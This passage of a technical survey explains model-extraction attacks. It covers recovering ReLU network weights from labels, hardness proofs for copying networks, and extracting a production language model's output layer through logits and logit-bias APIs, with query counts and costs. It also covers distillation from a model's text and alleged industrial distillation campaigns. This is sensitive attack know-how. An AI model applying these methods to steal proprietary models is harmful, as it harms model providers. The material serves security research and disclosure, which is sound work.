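| Target | Intersection points | Queries | Hidden neurons recovered | Same label as target |
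|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | 20,000 | 2^32.31 (5.3 billion) | 64 of 64 | 98.477% |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 400,000 | 2^36.62 (106 billion) | 93 of 96 | 99.948% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 layers | 20,000 | 2^32.30 (5.3 billion) | 64 of 64 | 100.000% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 6 layers | 400,000 | 2^36.62 (106 billion) | 95 of 96 | 99.744% |

The four missing neurons were active on at most 1% of the Gaussian inputs. With every weight vector scaled to length one, the largest error in any recovered hidden-layer vector was less than 0.00001. This small error is stronger evidence of a close copy than the agreement figures, because Gaussian noise looks nothing like digits or clothing. The copy with the lowest agreement had no missing neurons, so its errors probably came from limited numerical precision.

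More than 99.8% of the queries went into collecting intersection points. The deeper targets needed 20 times as many queries because the researchers collected 20 times as many points. At one dollar per thousand queries, the smaller attacks would cost about $5.3 million and the larger ones about $106 million. At 100 queries per second, a service would take 20 months to answer the queries for a smaller attack and more than 33 years for a larger one.

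Even with enough points, some signatures were wrong because, as with raw outputs, some groups of bends came from neurons in later layers. The copier detects these groups with a similar test, which checks whether the decision boundary bends where the supposed neuron's critical surface should meet it.

With labels alone, the copier may also mistake a flat piece of the decision boundary for a neuron's critical surface. This can happen because deep layers may have only a few patterns of active neurons, so many bends can lie on the same flat piece when seen from an intermediate layer. Ito and colleagues reject a candidate signature if, translated back to the input, it is parallel to a measured normal at nearly every bend in the group. For weights that a neuron's own bends do not reveal, they search for more informative intersection points or use cross-layer extraction.

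Finally, the copier checks all the signs in a layer together. If the signs are right, every measured normal should be a combination of the signatures of neurons active on its side. The copier repeatedly reverses the sign that most reduces the number of normals violating this condition, and stops when no single reversal reduces it further.

### The dispute over an artificial network

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues had already demonstrated a complete label-only attack in an update to their paper. Their target had 32 inputs, three hidden layers of 32 neurons and ten outputs. Ito and colleagues accept that this shows the attack is feasible, but argue that the target's construction made the signs much easier to find.

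That network was untrained. Its designers chose hidden-layer weight vectors at right angles to one another and adjusted the biases so that each neuron was active on about half of the sampled inputs. This makes it relatively easy to find intersection points at which every neuron in the earlier layers is active. From such a point, moving on the inactive side leaves the later layers unchanged until an earlier neuron switches. If a later neuron switches first, the copier must be on the active side and doesn't need hundreds of uncertain votes. The updated paper's experiments on a trained CIFAR-10 network still relied on access to the network's internals.

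The 2026 attack on trained networks partly addresses this objection, but its targets were also small, with only 16 neurons per hidden layer. Ito and colleagues found no always-active neurons in these networks, so the experiments did not test whether cross-layer extraction can recover such neurons from noisy, label-only measurements.

### Combining partial extraction with training

A copier who recovers only some of the signatures can keep them fixed and train the rest of the copy on labels. *Extraction meets Distillation* (October 2026) tested this combination. Its extraction stage used the target's gradients, hidden activations and parameters, so the results do not show what a copier could achieve with labels alone.

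On the two smallest artificial targets, the finished copies agreed with their targets on 98.90% to 99.92% of 5,000 held-out inputs. On two CIFAR-10 targets, agreement was only 56.40% and 58.29%, though the copies did better than ordinary distillation on three measures.

The researchers also tried Leaky ReLU, a version of PReLU with a fixed slope for negative values. In the largest artificial network, they recovered 51 to 57 neurons in the deepest hidden layer with Leaky ReLU and none with ReLU. Leaky ReLU did not consistently have this advantage in other networks and layers. When they stopped using the target's weights in the sign test, they recovered the signs less accurately, but the finished copies still agreed closely with their targets.

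## Are some networks impossible to extract?

Some small networks are impossible to extract in practice because they return zero on all but a tiny part of the input space, and finding that part can take more queries than anyone could ever send. Others cannot be copied even approximately in a practical amount of time, unless standard cryptographic assumptions are false. Researchers designed these networks by hand, and nobody appears to have proved that even an approximate copy of a useful trained network is infeasible.

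### A network that works like a combination lock

Suppose a pixel's brightness x is a whole number from 0 to 255. Three neurons can detect a single value, such as 200:

T(x) = ReLU(x − 199) − 2·ReLU(x − 200) + ReLU(x − 201)

At x = 200, this gives 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. At 199 and below, all three terms are zero, and at 201 and above they cancel. At 202, for example, they give 3 − 4 + 1 = 0.

We can add a second pixel y with a detector T₂ for the value 50, and have a neuron in a second hidden layer compute ReLU(T₁(x) + T₂(y) − 1).

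| x | y | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 200 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 0 |
| 200 | 50 | 1 |

The output is the same whether one pixel is right or neither is, so the copier gets no hint. With k pixels, the last neuron subtracts k − 1 instead of 1, and the output is zero unless all k values are right.

Jagielski and colleagues used networks of this kind to prove a lower bound on the number of queries needed. If each pixel can take p values, there are p^k possible combinations, each belonging to a different network. An answer of zero rules out only one of them, so in the worst case the copier needs about p^k queries. Choosing queries cleverly doesn't help, because every answer is zero until the copier tries the right combination.

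With ten pixels, the network has only 31 hidden neurons, but there are 256¹⁰, or about 10²⁴, combinations of pixel values. Trying them all at a million queries per second would take 38 billion years. The counting bound would allow 80 yes-or-no answers to identify the network, but each answer carries almost no information. High-precision outputs don't help either, since an output of zero reveals nothing more when it is given to more decimal places.

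In learning theory, a singleton is a function that picks out a single input. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) mentions singletons as a simple example of functions that no one can learn efficiently from queries alone.

So no method can guarantee functional equivalence for every network with a feasible number of queries. But a copy that always returned zero would be wrong on only one combination in 10²⁴. It would pass any realistic test on random inputs and be (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent for an extremely small δ.

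### Checking whether two networks are equivalent

A copier who had the weights of both networks might still be unable to tell whether they give the same output for every input. Jagielski and colleagues proved this by turning subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target, into a pair of networks.

Take the list 3, 5, 9 and 14 and the target 12. The first network always returns zero. The second has four inputs, each 0 or 1, which indicate the numbers to include. It calculates their sum s = 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 9x₃ + 14x₄ and then

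ReLU(s − 11.5) − 2·ReLU(s − 12) + ReLU(s − 12.5)

This is zero unless s = 12. The input (1, 0, 1, 0) selects 3 and 9, which sum to 12, and gives an output of 0.5, so the networks are not equivalent. If the target were 13, no selection would add up to it, and the networks would agree on every input. Deciding whether they are equivalent therefore requires solving the puzzle.

There are only 16 ways to select from four numbers, but about 10³⁰ ways to select from 100. Subset sum is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also give fast solutions to a large family of problems that have no known fast method. The hard cases need lists of large numbers, and the proof restricts the inputs to 0 and 1. If the inputs could be fractions, it would be easy to make s equal 12 or 13.

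Some copies can still be checked despite this result. If a copy's weights match the target's after reordering and rescaling, comparing them neuron by neuron shows that the networks are nearly equivalent. Checking is hard when the weights don't match in this way but the two networks might still compute the same function.

### Guarantees for one hidden layer

Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021) proved in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* that a copier can approximate any ReLU network with one hidden layer in polynomial time. The error is the average squared difference between the copy's and the original's outputs on Gaussian inputs, whose coordinates are independent draws from a bell curve. The number of queries grows polynomially with the number of inputs and neurons, the size of the weights and biases, and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error.

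Their theorem has to cover a one-input version of the lock, where the output is zero along a line except for a bump of width w. The usual binary search fails because the slope is zero at both ends of the line and almost certainly at the midpoint too. Finding the bump takes on the order of 1/w queries, so a bump 0.001 wide and 0.0005 high could take thousands of queries to find, but missing it adds at most about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ to the average squared error. Larger weights would make the bump taller, so missing it would add more error, which is why the query count has to depend on the size of the weights.

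Chen, Klivans and Meka avoid binary search by dividing a random line into equal intervals and comparing the slopes in different intervals. If many similar neurons nearly cancel, their kinks can be too close together to separate, but the researchers proved that a much smaller group of neurons can approximate such a cluster. They then fit a weighted sum of the neurons they have found. This produces a network whose outputs are close to the target's on average, though its weights may differ.

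### Exact copies of networks in general position

*An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) gives algorithms that recover networks exactly under stronger conditions. Daniely and Granot count the output layer, so their "three-layer" networks have two hidden layers.

The main condition for extracting a network with one hidden layer, whatever its width, is that the network is in general position, meaning that its weights have no special coincidences. For example, no two neurons may share a critical surface, and no two straight pieces along a coordinate axis may have the same formula. The bump breaks the second rule because the output is zero on both sides of it. Extraction takes a number of queries roughly proportional to the number of weights, plus a smaller number to locate the kinks.

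The algorithm also doesn't need to find each neuron's sign. Flipping a neuron's sign changes its output only by a linear term, so the copier can use either sign for each neuron and correct all the differences with a single linear formula at the end.

For two hidden layers, Daniely and Granot add two conditions:

- The first hidden layer has no more neurons than the network has inputs.
- A small change in any first-layer output always changes the network's output.

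The lock fails the second condition. Its last neuron is inactive almost everywhere, so changes in the detectors' outputs usually have no effect. With random weights, the condition usually holds if the second hidden layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first.

Randomly chosen weights have zero probability of producing a network outside general position. Daniely and Granot prove that adding a random number between −2^−d and 2^−d to every weight, where d is the number of inputs, is almost certain to make a network regular enough for their algorithm. But this result relies on exact outputs. For 784 inputs, the changes are at most about 10⁻²³⁶, and adding them to ordinary weights in 64-bit arithmetic would leave the weights unchanged. The algorithm could in theory detect a bump altered this slightly, but a real copier could not. Daniely and Granot acknowledge that limited precision could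 spoil the reconstruction.

Guarantees for noisy answers cover much simpler networks. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) presents what it calls the first efficient algorithm that fits a single ReLU neuron to noisy answers using a nearly minimal number of queries. The result assumes Gaussian inputs.

### Guarantees for attention

Language models also contain attention, a component that combines a sequence of vectors. A single attention head gives each vector xᵢ a score xᵢᵀWq, where q is the last vector in the sequence. It then turns the scores into weights with softmax and returns the weighted average of the values xᵢᵀv. The matrix W and the vector v are the unknowns.

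Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that a copier can recover both W and v with about d² queries, where d is the length of each vector. Suppose d = 1, W = 2 and v = 4. The sequence containing only the number 1 has a softmax weight of 1, so the output is v = 4. For the sequence 2, 1, the scores are 4 and 2, the weight on the first number is 0.881, and the output is 0.881·8 + 0.119·4 ≈ 7.52. Since the copier already knows v, it can calculate the weight from 7.52 and then find W = ln(0.881/0.119) = 2.

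When attention has several heads, the copier sees only the sum of their outputs. Two heads with the same W and with v equal to 1 and 3 produce the same sum as two heads with v equal to 2 and 2, so no number of queries can tell the two pairs apart. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, merge such heads and recover the rest. To separate the heads, they repeat one vector different numbers of times and observe how the output changes. For H distinct heads, this takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, or 131,057 for eight heads and vectors of length 64.

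Here too, the theorem assumes exact answers. With approximate answers, and under further conditions, the error in the recovered weights is at most a constant times the error in the outputs. But that constant depends on the target network, and Kim and Kim show that it can be arbitrarily large. They also extend their method to a one-layer Transformer, under additional conditions. In both papers the copier can send any vectors, but users of a language model normally send text.

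### Networks that compute pseudorandom functions

The lock is hard to copy exactly but easy to approximate. Some networks based on cryptography are hard even to approximate, such as one that computes a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to turn a string of bits into an output bit. Anyone with the key can calculate the output quickly. Without it, no polynomial-time method can distinguish the outputs from coin flips, even if it can choose the inputs.

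Suppose a copier could make good copies of all networks of a certain size, including some that compute a pseudorandom function. A code-breaker could use that copier to test an unknown function:

1. Let the copier query the function and build a copy.
2. Pick a new input at random.
3. Compare the copy's prediction with the function's answer.

If the answers are coin flips, the prediction is right half the time, however good the copier is. If they come from a pseudorandom function, a good copy predicts them correctly more often. Repeating the test would then distinguish the two cases, which the definition of a pseudorandom function rules out. So if the function is pseudorandom, no such copier exists.

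This argument applies to functions of bits and predates the work on copying neural networks. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes a result by Moni Naor and Omer Reingold about circuits with five layers of majority gates, each of which outputs the bit that most of its inputs share. If factoring certain large numbers is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all such circuits, even with chosen queries.

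A neural network with real inputs might leak more, because the copier can look for kinks between the bit values. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, closed this route with a construction based on work by Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi. Their network converts positive inputs to 1 and negative inputs to 0. It cannot jump instantly from 0 to 1, so it subtracts a penalty when an input is too close to zero:

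output = ReLU(F(bits) − penalty)

If the pseudorandom function F gives 1 and the penalty is 0.3, the output is 0.7. If F gives 0, the output is 0. The copier can calculate the penalty without knowing the key, so a query with real numbers reveals only the value of F for the corresponding bits. The network still has kinks, but they don't reveal the key.

Chen, Gollakota and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time method can copy every ReLU network with six hidden layers, even if the method sees raw outputs and the copy only has to be approximately right on Gaussian inputs. Their proof rules out an average squared error as low as 1/16. For comparison, always answering 0.5 would give an error of about 1/4.

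The six-layer result assumes that the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem, which is related to discrete logarithms, is hard. A large quantum computer could solve it. The researchers also give a version based on learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small random errors. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard for quantum computers too. That version also needs only a fixed number of layers, but the researchers do not state how many.

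These networks are hard to extract because of the computation required, not the number of queries. A few hundred answers could be enough to determine a 256-bit key, but finding it by trying every key would take up to 2²⁵⁶ attempts. The lock is different because its answers contain almost no information.

It is unclear how many hidden layers a network needs to be this hard to copy. Chen, Klivans and Meka's guarantee covers networks with one hidden layer, and the Diffie–Hellman result applies to networks with six or more. Daniely and Granot's algorithm handles many networks with two, but not all of them. Settling this would probably require progress on a long-standing question about the shallowest circuits that can compute pseudorandom functions.

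Fewer layers are enough to make a network hard to copy if the copier must accept random inputs instead of choosing them. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues showed that two hidden layers are enough, under a related assumption. *Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026), a preprint, reports a similar result for inputs drawn uniformly from a grid, based on the worst-case difficulty of problems about lattices (regular arrangements of points). This result applies even to copiers with quantum computers. Neither result rules out copying the same networks with chosen inputs.

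### Why experiments succeed anyway

Hardness proofs show that no method works on every network in a class, but a particular network, or most networks, may still be easy to copy. The proofs also describe how the work grows as networks get larger, so they don't rule out easy small cases. For example, a pseudorandom function with a 20-bit key can be broken by trying all of its roughly one million keys.

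Trained networks are also unlikely to contain a lock by accident. Daniely and Granot argue that a trained network is very likely to be in general position because training starts from random weights. They make an exception for pruned networks, in which many weights are set to zero after training. The argument is plausible but not a proof, because the weights are no longer random after training.

Trained networks can still have parts that are hard to find, such as the always-active neurons that Ito and colleagues found in deep networks and the unreachable weights in smaller ones. Published copies often leave out such parts, and how well the copies work depends on how often the missing parts affect the output.

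That frequency depends on the inputs. The always-zero copy of the lock is almost perfect if the pixel values are random, but it would be wrong half the time if half of the inputs contained the secret combination. Likewise, a guarantee for Gaussian inputs may not hold for photographs, whose neighbouring pixels tend to be similar rather than independent. The cryptographic result has the same limitation, even though it extends to other distributions with independent coordinates.

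Jagielski and colleagues note that natural data occupy a small, low-dimensional part of the input space, which makes high fidelity much easier to achieve than functional equivalence. But *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) constructs networks with one hidden layer that are hard to learn from random examples even when the inputs lie on a low-dimensional surface, again under a cryptographic assumption.

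Random weights can be a problem for trained copies too. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof that methods that learn from noisy averages over data, such as gradient descent, need exponentially more samples to learn deep random networks as depth increases. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues say the result covers a narrower group of methods, which use only correlations between inputs and answers. In either case, it does not apply to a copier who solves for weights at the kinks.

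### Could a useful network be provably hard to copy?

It is easy to build a network that is hard to copy exactly. One way is to add a ten-pixel lock, which outputs zero unless ten pixels have particular values, to one of the logits of a trained digit classifier. The classifier works as before on practically every image, but a copier might need about 10²⁴ queries to find the lock. This protects only the lock, so a copier who just wants a digit classifier can ignore it.

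A useful network that is hard to approximate would be more valuable to its owner, but none of the hardness proofs constructs one. The networks in those proofs compute functions chosen to look random, and nobody trained them to perform a task.

A useful network is also easier to approximate. If the target is highly accurate and a copier can match its accuracy by training on public data, the two networks must agree on most inputs, even if the copier never queries the target. Only the target's mistakes and the details of its scores could then be hard to predict. A useful target could be harder to approximate if its task were difficult to learn from the data available to the copier.

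## What do the outputs of a language model reveal?

The scores a language model gives to possible next words can reveal the width of its network and nearly all the information in its last layer. In 2024, researchers recovered that layer from two commercial OpenAI models for less than $20. But the last layer cannot answer questions by itself, and someone who wants a working copy may learn more from the text the model writes. In one small experiment, a copy trained on the target model's written solutions gained 96% of the target's extra skill at mathematics, while a copy trained on its highest next-word scores gained 12%.

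### Thousands of scores from a much shorter vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one token at a time. For each prompt p, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, converts the logits to probabilities with softmax and picks the next token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats. At each step, the model works like a classifier with tens of thousands of classes.

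The model computes its logits by multiplying a hidden vector by a matrix:

z = W·g(p)

The hidden vector g(p) is a list of h numbers that the rest of the network calculates from the prompt. The matrix W has one row of h weights for each token. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of LLaMA, a family of models with 32,000 tokens and hidden vectors of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. All 32,000 logits therefore depend on a much smaller set of numbers.

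The following model has a vocabulary of five tokens and hidden vectors with two entries. Its hidden vectors for three prompts are (1, 2), (3, 1) and (−1, 3).

| Token | Row of W | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| fox | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| hen | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| owl | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 | 7 |

A copier sees only the last three columns. Column C equals twice column A minus column B. The column for any other prompt would also be a combination of A and B, because every vector of two numbers is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1), and multiplying by W preserves the combination. In every column, for instance, the fox logit is the sum of the cat and dog logits. The model could never return the logits 1, 2, 4, 0 and 3, because the fox logit would have to be 3.

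The rank of the table is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. Here the rank is two, the length of the hidden vector. To find the hidden size of a real model, h, the copier collects logits for more and more random prompts. The rank rises with each new prompt until it reaches h, and then stops rising. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues needed slightly more than 2,048 prompts.

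Rounding errors complicate the count because they make every column slightly different from any combination of the others. The researchers used singular values, which measure how far the columns spread in each independent direction. For the table above, the singular values are about 10.3, 7.5 and 0. If the logits contained errors of about 0.01, the third value would be roughly that size instead of zero. The copier finds where the values drop by the largest ratio and counts the values before that drop.

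### Recovering the last layer

The same answers also reveal most of the information in W. If the copier puts the columns of logits side by side in a matrix Q, then Q = W·H, where the columns of H are the hidden vectors. The copier knows neither W nor H but can write Q as a product of two matrices of the same sizes as W and H.

In the small model, the copier can use columns A and B in place of W. This changes prompt C's hidden vector from (−1, 3) to (2, −1), but its logits stay the same. The hen logit, for example, is 0·2 + 5·(−1) = −5. The substitute matrix equals W·G, where G is the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). Carlini and colleagues instead used the singular value decomposition, a standard way of factorising a matrix. This method uses all the collected answers, which reduces numerical error.

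The logits don't reveal G, because the earlier layers could produce a differently mixed hidden vector that cancels it. This is a larger version of the freedom to reorder and rescale neurons. For LLaMA 7B, W has about 131 million weights and G has about 17 million unknown entries. Carlini and colleagues proved that nobody can recover W exactly from the logits of a transformer with residual connections (links that carry a layer's input past it), which most language models have. They suggest that storing each weight in 4 or 8 bits might narrow the possibilities for G, because only one G should turn every recovered weight into a permitted value. Finding that G is NP-hard in general.

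They tested the method on six open models, whose real weights they could inspect. The last column gives the root-mean-square error in W under the best choice of G.

| Model | Hidden size | Size found | Error in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 |
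| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 |

Randomly initialised weights would give an error of about 0.02, which is 33 to 670 times the error of the recovered weights. The one clear miscount, for GPT-2 Small, occurred because the model's hidden vectors have 768 entries but effectively vary in only 757 directions.

### How five scores became a whole vocabulary

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned all its logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the confidence scores, for the five most likely tokens. It also let users add a number of their choice, called a logit bias, to the logits of particular tokens, which developers use to make a model favour or avoid certain words. Users could combine the two features to recover every logit, up to an additive constant for each prompt.

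Suppose the small model returns log-probabilities for only its top two tokens. For prompt B, these are hen and fox, with logits of 5 and 4, so the copier cannot see owl. If the copier adds a bias of 10 to owl, its logit rises from −1 to 9, and the API returns −0.027 for owl and −4.027 for hen. As with a classifier's scores, subtracting one logarithm from the other cancels the softmax denominator. The hen logit is therefore 4 below the biased owl logit. Removing the bias of 10 puts it 6 above the original owl logit, which matches the true difference of 5 − (−1) = 6.

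When each answer includes five scores, the copier uses one token as the reference and learns the logits of four others. To find the hidden size, h, the copier needs logits for more than h prompts and more than h tokens per prompt, but not for the whole vocabulary. If h is 2,048, this takes at least 2,048²/4 queries, or about a million.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models:

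| Model | Hidden size | Queries to find size | Cost | Cost of whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

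OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct. Recovering the whole layer took fewer than 20 million queries for ada and fewer than 40 million for babbage, and the error in the weights was below 0.0007. Carlini and colleagues write that this second step worked on all five models, but they mark it in their results as not run on the last three, to keep those weights secure.

They agreed not to publish the size of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness. They spent less than $1,000 on queries to estimate the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.

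Google's PaLM-2 also had a vulnerable interface. After Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about the attack, both companies changed their APIs to prevent it or make it more expensive.

Removing the scores but keeping the logit bias would not have been enough. The copier could raise a token's bias until the model chose that token, and the bias required would show how far its logit was below the top one. This is the same idea as searching for a decision boundary with labels. Carlini and colleagues compared several versions:

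| What the API returns | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top five scores | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top score, with only two bias values allowed | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Chosen token only, simple binary search | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Chosen token only, best method | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Without scores, the best method needs about 15 times as many queries as it does with them, and its result is slightly less precise. This ratio is a little below the 20- to 100-fold difference that Tramèr and colleagues found in 2016 for much smaller models.

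### What restricted scores still show

The space in which a model's logits lie also works as a fingerprint. In the small model, the fox logit is always the sum of the cat and dog logits, but in a model with a different W, the logits would be related differently. Finlayson and colleagues showed that one complete set of outputs can be enough to identify which model produced it. Outsiders can also detect some updates, because changing W generally changes the space, while changing only the earlier layers does not.

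Much less is visible if the API returns only the top scores and accepts no bias. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, calculated how much a single answer of this kind leaves open. They first considered an API that returns the top K logits without converting them to probabilities. The copier knows only that each hidden logit is no higher than the lowest visible one, τ. The hidden tokens' combined probability can then be anything from zero to

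U = (V − K)·e^τ / (Z + (V − K)·e^τ)

where V is the size of the vocabulary and Z is the sum of the exponentials of the visible logits.

For prompt B with the top two logits visible, τ is 4 and Z is e⁵ + e⁴ ≈ 203. The other three tokens could together have any probability up to 45%. If the API returns log-probabilities instead, the copier can subtract the visible probabilities from 1 to find that the other three tokens total about 10%, but can't tell how much each one has.

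In tests on a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, U averaged 0.908 with the top 20 logits and was still 0.809 with the top 100. With the top 20 log-probabilities, the hidden share averaged 17.6%. Showing more logits also made the copies closer to the target, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their probabilities fell from 3.15 with 1 logit to 0.69 with 100.

These limits apply to each answer separately. A copier who already knew W could learn more, because the visible logits give equations for the hidden vector. In the small model, the logits for hen and fox are enough to determine the hidden vector, and therefore the other three logits. Qwen3-0.6B has a hidden vector of 1,024 numbers, so 20 logits determine very little of it.

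Even a few logits can reveal information about a model's input. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), researchers trained small classifiers to predict attributes of the input from the model's top 20 logits. The classifiers did better than chance with as few as 100 examples, including on attributes that users might expect to stay hidden. This leak matters most when someone other than the input's author can read the logits.

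Token choices can also reveal the constant that softmax discards. Computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones, so the effect of adding a bias depends slightly on a logit's actual size. This can determine which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Chen and Gong (2026) used this effect in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* to recover the original logits of Qwen3-0.6B from token choices alone, for all 128 test inputs on each of three common serving programs. They also recovered the complete output layer of a much smaller model, with 512 rows of 64 weights, up to the unknown G.

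The method requires an API that accepts token biases, always picks the highest-scoring token and computes the same logits each time. Knowing the extra constant brings a copier closer to the exact weights, but it would not improve the text a copy generates, because the constant doesn't affect the probabilities.

### One layer is not a functional copy

A copier who has W still cannot calculate an answer to a new prompt, because that requires the hidden vector, which only the earlier layers can produce. In LLaMA 7B, W contains about 2% of the roughly 7 billion weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to a second layer.

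The methods for ReLU networks don't recover the remaining layers of a language model. Text inputs make these methods hard to apply, and Carlini and colleagues point out that language models also return scores with limited precision and contain attention and other components that the methods cannot handle. Language models are also far larger than any network that researchers have extracted exactly. The last layer does reveal the network's width, which tends to indicate its total number of weights, and knowing this layer might make other attacks easier.

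In theory, detailed scores might still be enough to copy a model completely. Golowich and colleagues (2025), cited by Nie and colleagues, found that a large table of a language model's log-probabilities has approximately low rank. They also proved that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any model with this property from its conditional probabilities. But the algorithm needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and most commercial APIs return only the top few or none.

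### Learning from text

A copier who receives only text has label-only access, but each answer is a long series of labels, one per token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 16.6 bits, so an answer of 1,000 tokens can carry up to 16,600 bits. The actual amount is much lower because most text is easy to predict, but one answer can still contain far more information than a single label from a ten-class classifier.

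Distillation from text works like ordinary language-model training. The copier collects prompts and the target's answers, then trains the copy to give a high probability to each token the target wrote, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The copy usually starts as an already trained language model, so it only has to learn from the answers what the target does better.

Text can also reveal scores indirectly, because many services pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. If the same prompt produces "Paris" as the first word in 70 of 100 answers, the probability of "Paris" is about 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.05. Reducing that error to 0.005 would take about 10,000 answers. Copiers seldom need such precision, because training on many sampled answers pushes the copy towards the same probabilities as training on the scores would.

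Reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer, are especially useful for copying it. Suppose the question is how much 12 pens cost at three for $2. A copy trained on only the answer, "$8", learns only that this question leads to this number. If the trace is included, the copy can also learn from each step: dividing 12 by 3 to get four packs, then multiplying 4 by $2. The same steps occur in many other problems. Nie and colleagues point to DeepSeek's published work on its R1 model as evidence that reasoning ability can pass to another model through such traces, without access to logits.

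The copier can also have the copy write several answers, ask the target to grade them, and train the copy to write more answers like those with the highest grades. These grades give the copy feedback on its own mistakes, which a fixed collection of good answers might never cover.

### How much ability a copy gains

Nie and colleagues compared text with scores in an experiment on school mathematics. They made the target by training Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, a public collection of word problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. The copy started from the same original model. They then measured how much of the target's improvement the copy gained:

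share recovered = (copy's accuracy − original accuracy) / (target's accuracy − original accuracy)

The accuracies in the last column follow from this formula.

| What the copy trained on | Share recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top scores on the maths prompts | 12% | about 9% |
| All logits on the maths prompts | 56% | about 27% |
| The target's written solutions | 96% | about 43% |

Text did better than complete logits, even though logits contain more information about each token. This is probably because the copier received logits only for positions in the prompts, and a model's skill at mathematics shows mostly in the solution it writes afterwards. The copy trained on all logits closed 99% of the gap between its predicted probabilities and the target's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but gained only 56% of the skill. On programming tasks, copies trained on logits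 recovered 44 to 46% of the improvement, while a copy trained on written answers reached the target's level.

So hiding the scores would have done little to protect this target. But the experiment favoured the copier in several ways. The model was small, the copy started from the target's original version, and the prompts came from the task being copied. The target had also learned its skill from a public dataset, so a copier could have trained on the same problems without querying it. The percentages compare kinds of answer and do not show how many examples a copy of a leading commercial model would need.

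### The campaigns that providers allege

Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accuse Chinese AI companies of using distillation to copy American models on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had counted 16 million exchanges, which it attributed to three laboratories. In June, it accused Alibaba in a letter to two US senators. A Reuters report in The Standard, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, describes the letter. OpenAI published its own accusation on September 30 in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* gives the counts from that post. The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*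 (2026).

All the figures below are the accusers' own.

| Accuser | Accused | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | over 13 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, June | operators affiliated with Alibaba | over 28.8 million exchanges, almost 25,000 accounts |
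| OpenAI, September | a group with people linked to Moonshot at its core | 16,000 requests, over 4,000 users |
| US agencies, September | six companies | billions of tokens in millions of exchanges |

According to Anthropic, the Alibaba campaign lasted from April 22 to June 5, which works out to about 640,000 exchanges a day. The total is similar to the 20 million queries Truong and colleagues used to copy a small image classifier without any real images, but each exchange with a language model can return pages of text.

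Anthropic says the February campaigns focused on reasoning, coding and using software tools. It also says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for use in training. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

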